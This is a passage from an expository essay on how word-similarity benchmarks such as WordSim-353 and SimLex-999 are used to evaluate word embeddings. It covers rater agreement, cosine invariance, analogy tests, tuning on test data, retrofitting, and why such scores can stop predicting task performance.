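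The same pair of words can also get very different ratings on different lists. In *A critique of word similarity*, Batchkarov, Kober and colleagues (2016) converted the ratings to a common scale from 0 to 1 and found that *chicken–rice* scores 0.14 in SimLex-999 and 0.68 in MEN, while *man–woman* scores 0.33 and 0.84. They argue that neither list gives the true score, because what counts as similar depends on the application. For example, a program that judges whether a theatre review is favourable should treat "good acting" and "cluttered set" as very different, but one that looks for news about the theatre should treat them as similar.

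The size of the context window affects which kind of similarity the vectors capture. Chiu and colleagues explain this with the sentence "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". With a window of one word on each side, the neighbours of *discovers* are *scientist* and *star*, and the only neighbour of *telescope* is *with*. Because the two words share no neighbours, this sentence does not make their vectors more similar. The words that share neighbours with *discovers* are mostly verbs that could replace it, such as *observes* or *photographs*.

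With a window of five, every word in the sentence is a neighbour of every other. *Discovers* and *telescope* are a verb and a noun that share a topic, astronomy. They now also share four neighbours, so training makes their vectors more alike. This helps on a list whose raters gave high scores to associated words, but a part-of-speech tagger has to distinguish the verb from the noun.

Chiu and colleagues tested this explanation on the similarity and relatedness parts of WordSim-353, which Agirre, Alfonseca and colleagues had separated in *A Study on Similarity and Relatedness Using Distributional and WordNet-based Approaches* (2009).

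| | Window 1 | 4 | 16 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness pairs (ρ) | 0.543 | 0.602 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| Similarity pairs (ρ) | 0.747 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 0.778 |

Widening the window from 1 to 30 raised the relatedness score by 0.11 and the similarity score by only 0.03. This fits the explanation imperfectly, because the similarity score should have fallen, as the SimLex-999 score did.

The way the list was split may have affected the scores. The two parts have 252 and 203 pairs, or 455 in total, but the full list has only 353, so at least 102 pairs must be in both. The similarity part is also meant to leave out pairs like *cup–coffee*, so vectors that put such words close together aren't penalized for it. SimLex-999 has many such pairs, with low ratings.

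### Common words and rare words

Schnabel and colleagues found that a simple classifier could often tell from a word's vector alone whether the word was common or rare. They first scaled all the vectors to the same length, so the classifier could use only their directions. They tried cut-offs between "rare" and "common" from 100 to 50,000 occurrences in the corpus. The classifier beat guessing for all six embedding methods, and for GloVe and TSCCA it was nearly always right at cut-offs up to 1,000.

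Much of this effect must come from the method, because GloVe and CBOW, the two best methods on the similarity tests, differed greatly in how much information about word frequency their vectors contained. The rest may come from English itself, if common words tend to be close in meaning to other common words.

Cosine similarity depends on direction, so frequency can affect it too. To see whether it did, Schnabel and colleagues took the C&W vectors and looked up the 1,000 nearest neighbours of every word in WordSim-353. They gave each neighbour a frequency rank (1 for the commonest word in the corpus) and averaged these ranks at each position, from the nearest neighbour to the thousandth. The closer neighbours tended to be commoner words. The relationship followed a power law with an exponent of 0.17:

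average frequency rank ∝ (position among neighbours)^0.17

By this rule, the average frequency rank of the thousandth neighbours is about 3.2 times that of the first. (The formula printed in the paper has the two quantities the other way round, which doesn't fit its own graph.)

Faruqui and colleagues take the result to mean that words of similar frequency get higher cosines than their meanings justify. They may be right, but WordSim-353 consists mostly of fairly common words, so the experiment can't distinguish this effect from a general tendency for words to have higher cosines with common words.

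Neither paper measured how much this changes ρ, and the effect could go either way. In *Intrinsic Evaluations of Word Embeddings*, Gladkova and Drozd (2016) suspect that frequency also influences human ratings of relatedness. If it does, some of the agreement between vectors and people comes from frequency affecting both, and a method that removed the effect of frequency from its vectors might score lower.

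Faruqui and colleagues also describe a related problem with hubs, which are words whose vectors are close to those of very many other words. A pair that contains a hub tends to rank too high, whatever the other word means. Researchers have proposed corrections for nearest-neighbour searches, but Faruqui and colleagues say it is still unclear whether these would work for scoring word pairs.

### One vector for several meanings

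WordSim-353 gives *bank–money* a score of 8.5 out of 10, which makes sense only if *bank* means a financial institution. Skip-gram and GloVe learn a single vector for *bank* from every sentence that contains it, including those about rivers.

Suppose, to simplify, that the vector for *bank* is a mixture of a finance direction and a river direction at right angles to each other, and that *money* points entirely in the finance direction. If the mixture is four-fifths finance, the vector is (0.8, 0.2) and its cosine with *money* is 0.97. If a corpus of travel writing reverses the proportions, the cosine drops to 0.24. The second vector would do worse on the test, although it describes the use of *bank* in its own corpus just as well. Gladkova and Drozd make the same point about *apple*, which may be closer to *computer* or to *pear* depending on the text.

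Leaving ambiguous words out of the tests would be a poor solution because it would remove many common words, which tend to have more meanings. Huang and colleagues instead built a dataset in which raters judge words within sentences. Faruqui and colleagues give the example of *bank* in "along the east bank of the river" and *money* in a phrase about money laundering. This pair should get a low score, but a method with one vector per word gives it the same cosine in every sentence, so the dataset is a fair test only for methods that can tell the senses apart.

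### How far the raters agreed

Batchkarov and colleagues looked at the individual ratings behind WordSim-353. Thirteen people gave *tiger–cat* scores ranging from 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the dataset's 5,189 ratings, 535 (10.3%) were more than two points out of ten away from the average for their pair.

To compare this with other labelling work, they sorted the scores into two to five equal bins and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The averages for WordSim-353 and MEN ranged from 0.21 to 0.62, depending on the dataset, the number of bins and the method of comparison. Published figures for labelling sentiment, sorting texts and judging whether one sentence follows from another were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. The comparison is rough, because two nearly equal scores on either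 side of a bin's edge count as a disagreement.

These figures make the ratings look worse than they are, since a model is compared with the average rating and much of the disagreement cancels out. If two raters correlate at *r*, a standard formula in psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates how well the average of *k* raters would correlate with the average of another *k*:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

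Hill and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.61 between raters for WordSim-353. With 13 raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the averaged ratings a reliability of about 0.95, so random disagreement between raters can't account for much of the trouble with the scores.

Averaging the ratings doesn't remove habits the raters share. In WordSim-353, *money–dollar* scores 8.42 and *tiger–mammal* scores 6.85, although in both pairs one word names a kind of the other. Gladkova and Drozd see no theoretical reason to rank either pair higher. They think people respond to how common the words are, how typical the example is and how quickly one word brings the other to mind.

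They expect judgements in the middle of the scale to be the least reliable. Raters can easily recognise synonyms such as *phone* and *telephone* and dismiss unrelated words. But someone deciding whether *tea* or *drinks* is closer to *coffee* has to compare two different relations, and there is no agreed way to do that.

Gladkova and Drozd did not test this with raters, but Batchkarov and colleagues' analysis of MEN gives it some support. Two of MEN's creators had rated all 3,000 pairs on a seven-point scale, and their scores clustered as if the scale had only three points. They differed by more than two points on 313 pairs, and by as many as six on some. If even the dataset's creators used only about three levels, the exact order of the pairs with middling scores probably means little, but it still affects Spearman's ρ.

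### What the angle between two vectors depends on

Cosine similarity is itself open to question. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple models of the kind used to recommend films. Such a model learns a vector for each user and each film, and uses the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector to predict whether the user will watch the film. People often use the cosine between two films' vectors to measure how similar the films are.

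A small example shows what can go wrong. Let a user's vector be (1, 4) and two films' vectors be (2, 1) and (2, −1). The dot products are 6 and −2, and the cosine between the films is 0.6. Now double the second number in both films' vectors and halve it in the user's:

| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Predictions | Cosine between films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 6 and −2 | 0.6 |
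| (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 6 and −2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, −4) | 6 and −2 | −0.6 |

All three versions make the same predictions, but the films are fairly similar in the first, unrelated in the second and nearly opposite in the third.

Whether training leaves this freedom open depends on the penalty that it uses to keep the model simple. Let the matrix X record which users watched which films, and let A and B be the matrices of numbers to be learned, with the films' vectors as the rows of B. Steck and colleagues compare two common training objectives, in which λ sets the strength of the penalty:

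1. minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

In the first objective, A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. Multiplying a column of A by some number and dividing the matching column of B by it leaves that product unchanged, so the scaling is arbitrary. In a model with as many dimensions as films, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different films a cosine of 0. The second objective penalises A and B separately, so rescaling them changes the penalty, and only one set of cosines is possible. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity.

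Their proof covers only linear models. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but don't demonstrate any. Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, 2026) accepts the result but argues that the fault lies in the training. If the program keeps every vector at length 1 throughout training, the axes can't be stretched arbitrarily, because that would change the vectors' lengths. (His proof overlooks cases in which stretching one axis and shrinking another leaves the lengths unchanged, but this is very unlikely for thousands of different vectors at once.) Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions.

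Word embeddings have the same weakness, as Carrington, Bharath and Preston argued in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019). Skip-gram's formula for the probability of a neighbour uses only dot products between word vectors and context vectors, so stretching one set and shrinking the other to match leaves the probabilities unchanged. Carrington and colleagues measured the effect on test scores using two public sets of vectors with 300 numbers per word, one made with GloVe and one with word2vec, the software that includes skip-gram and CBOW. They first transformed the vectors with a fixed rule that makes the axes uncorrelated and equal in overall size. Separately, they searched for the stretching of the 300 axes that gave the highest score on each test.

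| Vectors and test | As published (ρ) | Axes equalised | Stretched to fit the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, WordSim-353 | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| GloVe, WordSim-353 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| word2vec, SimLex-999 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.583 |
| GloVe, SimLex-999 | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.560 |

The last column shows only how far the score can move, not a real improvement, because the search used the test's own answers and had 300 numbers to adjust. The middle column is more informative because its rule doesn't use the ratings. On WordSim-353, word2vec's lead over GloVe shrinks from 0.099 to 0.004, even though the two versions of each set fit the training objective equally well. On SimLex-999, the lead stays at about 0.07.

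Although the vectors can be scaled in different ways, ordinary training doesn't pick a scaling at random. When Carrington and colleagues randomly stretched the GloVe vectors 1,000 times, the published vectors scored better than most of the stretched versions.

This is also one reason similarity scores can fail to predict task performance. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, a 2026 paper, points out that such transformations change cosines but keep the information in the vectors, so a network trained on a task can still use it.

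### King − man + woman

The best-known analogy question is *king* − *man* + *woman*, which is supposed to give *queen*. The standard set, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, has 19,544 questions of 14 kinds, such as capitals and countries or singulars and plurals. For a question of the form "*a* is to *a\** as *b* is to what?", the program looks for the word nearest to

*a\** − *a* + *b*

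Most programs don't allow *a*, *a\** or *b* as an answer. When Linzen (2016) removed this restriction in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was *b* itself in 93% of cases and *a\** in another 5%. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily show that a relation such as singular to plural corresponds to the same step in the space for every pair of words.

The restriction inflates the score because the step from *a* to *a\** is often short. *Banana* and *bananas* occur in similar contexts, so their vectors differ little. Adding that small difference to *apple* gives a vector close to *apple*, and once the program has ruled out *apple*, the nearest remaining word may well be *apples*. Linzen found that taking the nearest neighbour of *b*, without using the other two words, answered 70% of the plural questions correctly. Subtracting the difference instead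 of adding it still answered 45% correctly.

As Linzen acknowledges, a person would also rule out the three words in the question, so the restriction is reasonable unless the score is used as evidence of consistent steps. If the steps are consistent, reversing the questions should make no difference, but it lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, and from 90% to 53% for common capitals.

It can also change which embedding looks best. Linzen compared three sets of skip-gram vectors that differed in their context windows:

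| Window | Analogy accuracy | Nearest neighbour of *b* alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The vectors with the narrowest window had the lowest accuracy but gained the most from the step itself, so they gave the strongest evidence of consistent relations.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the test on a widely used set of vectors trained on Google News, but without the restriction. Accuracy fell from 74% to 21%, and from 75% to 47% with a variant that multiplies and divides cosines instead of adding and subtracting them.

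Nissim and colleagues were mainly concerned with analogies that people cite as evidence of prejudice in embeddings, such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". The usual program can't answer *doctor* here, because it excludes words that appear in the question. When they allowed that answer, both methods gave it, whether the question used *man* and *woman* or *he* and *she*. They don't doubt that embeddings contain human biases, but a question can't reveal those biases if the program isn't allowed to give the unbiased answer.

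*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) used a harder set of 98,000 questions covering 40 relations. Without the restriction, *b* was again the most likely result. With it, accuracy was about 59% for inflections such as plurals, but only 8% for derived words such as *happiness* from *happy*, which tend to lie further from the original word. The restriction can also lower scores. A program that may not repeat a word from the question cannot correctly answer "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", because the answer is *white*.

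A low analogy score also doesn't prove that the vectors lack the information. Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a method that learned from several example pairs at once recovered relations that the single-step sum had missed in the same vectors.

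## What happened when researchers worked to raise the scores?

Once similarity scores influenced which embeddings looked best in published papers, researchers had a reason to choose methods and settings that raised those scores. Making an embedding involves many small decisions, such as the width of the context window and the weight given to very common words. A researcher who trains fifty versions and publishes the one with the highest ρ has used the test both to choose the embedding and to evaluate it.

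### Choosing settings on the test itself

To avoid tuning on the test data, machine learning researchers usually train on one part of a dataset, choose settings on another and report the score on a third. Faruqui and colleagues point out in their 2016 critique that the similarity lists had no such division, so anyone who chose settings by score was tuning on the test. Most of the lists were also too short to divide. Half of the ten standard ones have fewer than 300 pairs, though two long lists raise the average to about 781. Rastogi, Van Durme and Arora (2015), in *Multiview LSA*, admit that the problem may affect "both in our own work and throughout the existing literature".

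One test consists of 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. *Don't count, predict!* (Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski, 2014) reports that two researchers tuned a method based on word counts to a score of 100% by exploring its settings very thoroughly. The best of the paper's own 36 count-based models got 76%.

Tuning ordinary settings on the test itself, though, inflated scores only slightly. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015), Levy, Goldberg and Dagan compared picking the best settings for each whole list with picking settings on one half of a list and scoring them on the other. The difference averaged about 0.01. With a context window of two words, it was 0.001 on the 3,000 pairs of MEN and 0.027 on the 287 pairs of MTurk-287. Some published improvements were no bigger than that.

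### How big a gain has to be

Even an untuned score is imprecise, because a different 353 word pairs of the same kind would have given a different ρ. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert ρ to another scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

On this scale the standard error is about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* pairs. A ρ of 0.65 becomes 0.775, and with 353 pairs the standard error is 0.053. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.71. For a ρ of 0.80 on the 30 Miller–Charles pairs, the interval is about 0.62 to 0.90. (The method was designed for Pearson correlations, so for Spearman's ρ these intervals are slightly too narrow.)

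Scores of 0.65 and 0.69 on WordSim-353 may still be distinguishable, because both models are tested on the same pairs. A list that happens to be hard will usually lower both scores, and the gap between them will change less than either score does. Steiger's test (1980) accounts for this by using the correlation between the two models as well as each model's correlation with the human ratings. The more the models agree, the smaller the gap that counts as significant.

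Papers often gave only the models' scores, which aren't enough to run the test. Rastogi and colleagues therefore worked out a "minimum required difference" for each list, depending on how strongly the two models correlate. These are their figures for the 5% level:

| List | Pairs | Models correlate at 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 3,000 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 0.052 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
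| WordSim-353 | 353 | 0.087 | 0.067 | 0.039 |
| RG-65 | 65 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.092 |
| MC-30 | 30 | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.138 |

A gap below the threshold can be significant, although Rastogi and colleagues say it never can. Their formula gives a gap that is large enough for any two scores, and the required gap is largest when both scores are close to 0. For two models that score about 0.65 on WordSim-353 and correlate at 0.9, a one-sided Steiger's test requires a gap of about 0.029, not 0.039. The table is still a useful rough guide. A gain of 0.01 on WordSim-353 is very little evidence that a new method is better than an old one, unless the two models rank the pairs almost identically.

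### Counting against predicting

The best-known dispute over these scores was whether neural methods such as skip-gram and CBOW had made the older count-based ones obsolete. Baroni and colleagues compared 36 count-based models with 48 CBOW models, all built from the same 2.8 billion words. They used 14 tests, including similarity lists, synonym questions, analogies and sorting nouns into categories. With the best settings for each test, CBOW won 13 and tied one. On WordSim-353 it scored 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the count-based models, and on MEN it scored 0.80, compared with 0.72.

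Baroni and colleagues called this a "resounding victory" for the neural models, even though they had long worked on count-based methods and admitted to a "secret wish" that the excitement about neural ones would turn out to be hype. The result also did not depend on tuning on the test. When they chose one model of each type by its score on the 65 Rubenstein–Goodenough pairs and tried both on the other lists, the neural model, CBOW, still led the count-based one by 0.71 to 0.59 on WordSim-353.

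Levy and colleagues suspected that the gains came from something other than prediction. Word2vec, the software for skip-gram and CBOW, includes several adjustments that its users rarely thought about, and some of them can also be applied to counts. One concerns pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word *w* and a context *c* occur together with how often they would by chance:

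PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

If a context is very rare, P(c) is tiny, so a single chance co-occurrence with a word produces a high PMI. Word2vec has a related weakness and reduces it by raising the context counts to the power 0.75. A context that is 10,000 times as common as another then counts as only 1,000 times as common, which reduces the influence of rare contexts. When Levy and colleagues did the same with PMI, scores rose by more than three points per test on average.

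Another setting is whether to weight the axes in singular value decomposition (SVD), which compresses a table of counts into short vectors. The textbook method multiplies each axis by a weight that SVD computes. Leaving the weights out raised the average similarity score from 0.551 to 0.612 with a two-word window, and from 0.484 to 0.584 with a ten-word one. Baroni and colleagues had left them in. The two versions differ only in how far each axis is stretched. Carrington and colleagues showed, for other vectors, that stretching the axes can change similarity scores a lot.

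Levy and colleagues built 672 sets of vectors from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The table shows averages over their six similarity lists, calculated from their results for a two-word window. PPMI is PMI with negative values set to 0.

| Method | Adjustments off | Word2vec's settings | Tuned on the other half of the list | Tuned on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts (PPMI) | 0.553 | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.623 |
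| Compressed counts (SVD) | 0.612 | 0.629 | 0.633 | 0.646 |
| Skip-gram | 0.585 | 0.608 | 0.630 | 0.642 |
| GloVe | 0.532 | 0.536 | 0.573 | 0.582 |

CBOW with word2vec's settings averages 0.615, which is 0.06 higher than plain counts but less than 0.01 higher than counts with the same settings, and slightly lower than compressed counts. So Baroni and colleagues had measured a real difference between the models they built, but much of it came from the settings and not from prediction.

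The neural methods still clearly beat the count-based ones on one test, a set of grammatical analogies such as *good* is to *best* as *smart* is to *smartest*. Skip-gram got 64% of these right, and the best count-based method got 54%. Levy and colleagues warn that other data and tasks might give different results. Neither group used a downstream task, so their results do not show which vectors would work better in a tagger or a translation system.

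### Adding a dictionary

Other researchers raised the scores by giving the vectors information that isn't in the training text. In *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014) adjusted finished vectors so that words listed as related in a reference source moved closer together. Their sources included WordNet and the Paraphrase Database (PPDB), an automatically built collection in which two English words count as paraphrases if they share a foreign translation. With their settings, each word's new vector is halfway between its original vector and the average of its related words' current vectors. The program repeats this update about ten times, which takes seconds.

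Suppose *jailed* starts at (1, 0), *imprisoned* starts at (0, 1), and each is the other's only neighbour. They settle at (⅔, ⅓) and (⅓, ⅔), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. The table shows how the same procedure affected the scores of two public sets of vectors, in points out of 100. The sentiment classifier used the average of the word vectors in each sentence.

| Vectors and added source | MEN | WordSim-353 | Grammatical analogies | Sentiment accuracy |
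|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe + PPDB | +1.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| GloVe + WordNet synonyms | 0.0 | +0.5 | −12.4 | +0.7 |
| Skip-gram + PPDB | +5.4 | +4.4 | −2.3 | +0.9 |
| Skip-gram + WordNet synonyms | +0.7 | 0.0 | −13.6 | +0.7 |

Most of the sentiment scores rose a little, including those for two other sets of vectors. Faruqui and colleagues report a significance test for only one of these gains, a statistically significant 1.4 points. Scores on grammatical analogies fell by much more. Faruqui and colleagues attribute these losses to adding information about meaning to vectors that are then tested on grammar. This explanation fits the trade-off that Rogers and colleagues later found between synonyms and grammatical forms.

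In *From Paraphrase Database to Compositional Paraphrase Model and Back* (2015), Wieting, Bansal and colleagues retrained skip-gram vectors on 112,894 word pairs from PPDB. The training aimed to make the two words in each pair closer to each other, by a fixed margin, than to any other word in the batch. The resulting Paragram vectors, with 25 numbers per word, scored 0.56 on SimLex-999, while skip-gram scored 0.21 with 25 numbers and 0.38 with 1,000. The researchers chose the settings on WordSim-353, so SimLex-999 was a fair test, and they used Steiger's test to check the gain over the larger skip-gram vectors.

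For the vectors they used in later tasks, they instead chose the settings that scored highest on SimLex-999. That raised the score by only 0.01, to 0.57. A sentiment classifier using these vectors got 80.9% of sentences right, compared with 77.0% using skip-gram vectors of the same length and 79.6% using ones twice as long. The new vectors therefore improved results on a downstream task, but the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the paraphrases from that of choosing settings by SimLex-999.

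Text-based methods have particular trouble with opposites, because *cheap* and *expensive* occur in nearly the same contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) used 31,828 pairs of synonyms and 12,802 pairs of opposites. It pulled synonyms together and pushed opposites apart until they were at right angles, and tried to keep each word close to its original neighbours. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues, 2017) refined the idea in a method called Attract-Repel. This method moves two synonyms only if some other word in the batch is too close to one of them, and it also uses translations into other languages.

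| Vectors | Added to the text | SimLex-999 (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Nothing | 0.41 |
| GloVe, retrofitted | Paraphrases | 0.53 |
| GloVe, counter-fitted | Synonyms and opposites | 0.58 |
| *Average agreement between two raters* | | *0.67* |
| Paragram-SL999 | Paraphrases | 0.69 |
| Paragram-SL999, counter-fitted | Paraphrases, synonyms and opposites | 0.74 |
| Attract-Repel | Synonyms and opposites in four languages | 0.75 |
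| *Average agreement of one rater with the mean rating* | | *0.78* |

Paragram-SL999, a later version with 300 numbers per word, scored 0.69, passing the 0.67 that most earlier work had treated as the ceiling. In the counter-fitting paper, Mrkšić and colleagues argue that 0.78 is a fairer comparison because it is measured against the mean rating, as models' scores are. In the Attract-Repel paper, they note that the settings for Paragram-SL999 had been tuned on SimLex-999, so its score and those of methods that start from it are not comparable with the rest. They chose their own settings using WordSim-353.

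Mrkšić and colleagues also ran Attract-Repel on random vectors, which contain nothing learned from text. With English synonyms and opposites alone, these scored 0.54 on a version of SimLex-999 with new ratings. Adding the other languages raised this to 0.66, the same score Attract-Repel reached when it started from vectors trained on English Wikipedia, which had scored 0.32 on their own. In German, Italian and Russian, starting from vectors trained on text still helped. By 2017, a high score no longer showed that a program had learned about meaning from plain text.

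### Did the tasks improve too?

Mrkšić and colleagues tested counter-fitting on dialogue state tracking, in which a program keeps track of what a user has asked for, such as a cheap Indian restaurant. They used the vectors to find other ways of saying each option, so that the program would recognise *pricey* as *expensive*. A vector space that puts *cheap* next to *expensive* is harmful here, so vectors need much the same property to do well on this task as to score well on SimLex-999.

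| Vectors | SimLex-999 (ρ) | Restaurants | Tourist information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.6 | 60.5 |
| GloVe | 0.41 | 72.5 | 60.9 |
| GloVe, counter-fitted | 0.58 | 73.4 | 62.8 |
| Paragram-SL999 | 0.69 | 73.2 | 61.5 |
| Paragram-SL999, counter-fitted | 0.74 | 73.5 | 61.9 |

Counter-fitting improved both sets of vectors in both domains. But the size of the gain on SimLex-999 was a poor guide to the size of the gain in dialogue tracking. Counter-fitted Paragram beat counter-fitted GloVe by 0.16 on SimLex-999 but by only 0.1 points on restaurants, and it lost by 0.9 points on tourist information. The tourist test has only 225 dialogues, so the difference there could be due to chance. For the dialogue experiments, Mrkšić and colleagues also told the program that the options for each request were opposites (*Chinese* and *Indian*, for example), and they conclude that this mattered at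 least as much as the starting vectors.

Attract-Repel also improved dialogue tracking, with larger gains in Italian and German than in English. In 2017, Mrkšić and colleagues still described the value of such methods for downstream tasks as "relatively unexplored". The improvements they list are all in tasks that depend on meaning: dialogue tracking, understanding spoken requests and judging whether one word's meaning implies another's.

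### Did the test get worse, or had it never worked?

This history would be an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people aim at it, only if similarity scores had predicted task performance better before researchers began working to raise them. Testing this would require taking embeddings from successive years and calculating the correlation between scores and task performance for each year. Bakarov's short history of embedding evaluation, which covers 2007 to 2017, mentions no such study. Schnabel and colleagues and Tsvetkov and colleagues published their comparisons in 2015, when the public leaderboard was already running, so their results can't serve as a "before" measurement.

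For tagging and chunking, the test probably never worked well. Chiu and colleagues had added no dictionary to their nine embeddings and had not selected them for high scores, yet WordSim-353 still ranked them nearly backwards. Tuning had some effect on this evidence, because the designers of embedding methods had already tuned some of the settings, as Levy and colleagues note. But that can't easily explain why a wider window raised one score and lowered the other.

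The dictionary experiments come closest to directly testing what happens when people raise the scores, because they compare the same vectors before and after. Sentiment classification and dialogue tracking mostly improved along with similarity, though by smaller and less predictable amounts, while grammatical analogies often got worse. If aiming at the test weakened its link to tasks, the effect should appear in tasks about meaning, where a link existed beforehand.

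## Why would a test stop tracking what it stands for?

A proxy can stop tracking its target when people aim at the score. It can also fail because researchers checked it under narrow conditions, because the systems they compare have changed, or because they now want something else from those systems. The history of word embeddings has an example of each of these last three causes.

### Four ways to come apart

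A test that works under narrow conditions may not work as well under broader ones. SimLex-999 had a perfect record on chunking with Chiu and colleagues' nine embeddings, which differed only in their context windows. That record did not carry over to Tsvetkov and colleagues' more varied vectors and tasks about meaning, where MEN predicted the results better.

A correlation between a test and a task may hold for one group of systems but not for another. In Wang and colleagues' data, WordSim-353 ranked the six embeddings trained on the same text in almost exactly the order of their chunking performance. It did not do so for the full set of 16, although the word list, the task and the network were the same.

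In the dictionary experiments, people optimised the score. With lists of synonyms and opposites, Attract-Repel raised even random vectors to 0.54 on a version of SimLex-999.

The target changed in 2018 with the language models ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and BERT, from Google. These models compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, so *bank* gets one vector in a sentence about loans and another in a sentence about rivers. WordSim-353 requires a single cosine for *bank–money*, and a researcher can get one from such a model only by choosing particular sentences or averaging over many. Developers who used BERT also usually adjusted the whole network to their task, so they wanted to know how well it would learn that task. A test of fixed vectors could have predicted the old target perfectly without predicting this.

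Only one of these failures requires anyone to optimize for the test score. Simple arithmetic shows how a change in the systems can weaken or even reverse a correlation without anyone doing so.

### The same error among more similar systems

Suppose that a system's score S is its target value T plus an error e that has nothing to do with T:

S = T + e

The covariance of S and T is then just the variance of T, because the error adds nothing to it. Dividing by the two standard deviations (sd), which measure spread, gives the correlation:

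corr(S, T) = var T / (sd T × sd S) = sd T / √(var T + var e)

Suppose the error has a spread of 0.5. If the targets have a spread of 1, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 0.25), or 0.89. If the poor methods then disappear and the targets of those that remain have a spread of only 0.3, the correlation drops to 0.3/√(0.09 + 0.25), or 0.51. The test is as accurate as before, but the remaining methods are more alike, so the same errors are larger relative to the differences between them.

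A correlation can weaken when it is computed over a narrow range of scores, which psychologists call range restriction. Across the six embedding methods in Schnabel and colleagues' figures, WordSim-353 had a rank correlation of 0.94 with sentiment classification. Among the three methods that scored best on WordSim-353, the correlation was 0.5. Three methods are too few to prove much, but their sentiment scores were within one point of each other, so small errors could change their order.

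The same model shows how much to trust a high score. If T and e both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and the average target is μ, the expected target of a system that scores *s* is:

E[T | S = *s*] = μ + (var T / (var T + var e)) × (*s* − μ)

When the targets have a spread of 1, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so a system that scores one point above average should be about 0.8 above average on the target. When the spread is 0.3, the fraction is 0.09/0.34, and a system with the same score should be only about 0.26 above average. High scorers tend to have been lucky, and luck accounts for more of a high score when the systems are more alike.

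Picking the top scorers also restricts the range. If selection shrinks the spread of scores to a fraction *u* of what it was, a correlation of *r* becomes:

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

The table applies this to the case with a correlation of 0.89, taking the average target as 0.

| Systems kept | Correlation among them | Average score | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
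| Top 10% | 0.64 | 1.96 | 1.57 |
| Top 1% | 0.53 | 2.98 | 2.38 |
| Top one in a million | 0.35 | 5.53 | 4.43 |

Selecting systems more strictly by test score leaves better systems, but the scores of those that remain correlate less with what the test stands for. A weak correlation among a field's leading systems therefore doesn't prove that choosing them by score was a mistake.

### When one setting helps the test and hurts the task

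Range restriction can pull a correlation towards zero, but in this model it can't produce anything like the −0.98 that Chiu and colleagues found between MEN and chunking. That takes a trade-off. Let A be the test score and B the performance on the task:

A = g + w
B = g − w

Here g is general quality, such as how much the vectors learned from their training text, and w is a choice that raises the test score and lowers task performance, such as a wider context window. If g and w vary independently, the covariance of A and B is var g − var w. Each of the two has a variance of var g + var w, so:

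corr(A, B) = (var g − var w) / (var g + var w)

If g has a variance of 1 and w a variance of 0.25, the correlation is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. If the variance of g falls to 0.04, the correlation becomes −0.21/0.29, or about −0.72. The mix of systems has changed, but the test and the task work as they did before.

Two research teams can therefore find correlations with opposite signs and both be right. Torregrossa and colleagues varied the amount of text and training a great deal, so their 140 embeddings are like the first mix. Chiu and colleagues trained their nine embeddings on the same text and changed only the window, so g hardly varied. When g doesn't vary at all, the formula gives a correlation of −1, close to what they found for MEN. SimLex-999 scores fell as the window widened, so in this model SimLex-999 behaves like g − w and correlates perfectly with the task.

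The model is too simple to predict the size of a real correlation. A setting rarely helps the test by exactly as much as it hurts the task. If B is instead g − *k*w, for some positive number *k*, the correlation changes sign where var g equals *k* times var w. Random error in either measurement shrinks the correlation towards zero but does not change its sign.

Once every serious group trains on billions of words, general quality may vary little between embeddings, while people still choose different context windows. Progress could then cause a test that once separated good embeddings from bad ones to start ranking the wrong ones higher, even if nobody has tuned anything to it.

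### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

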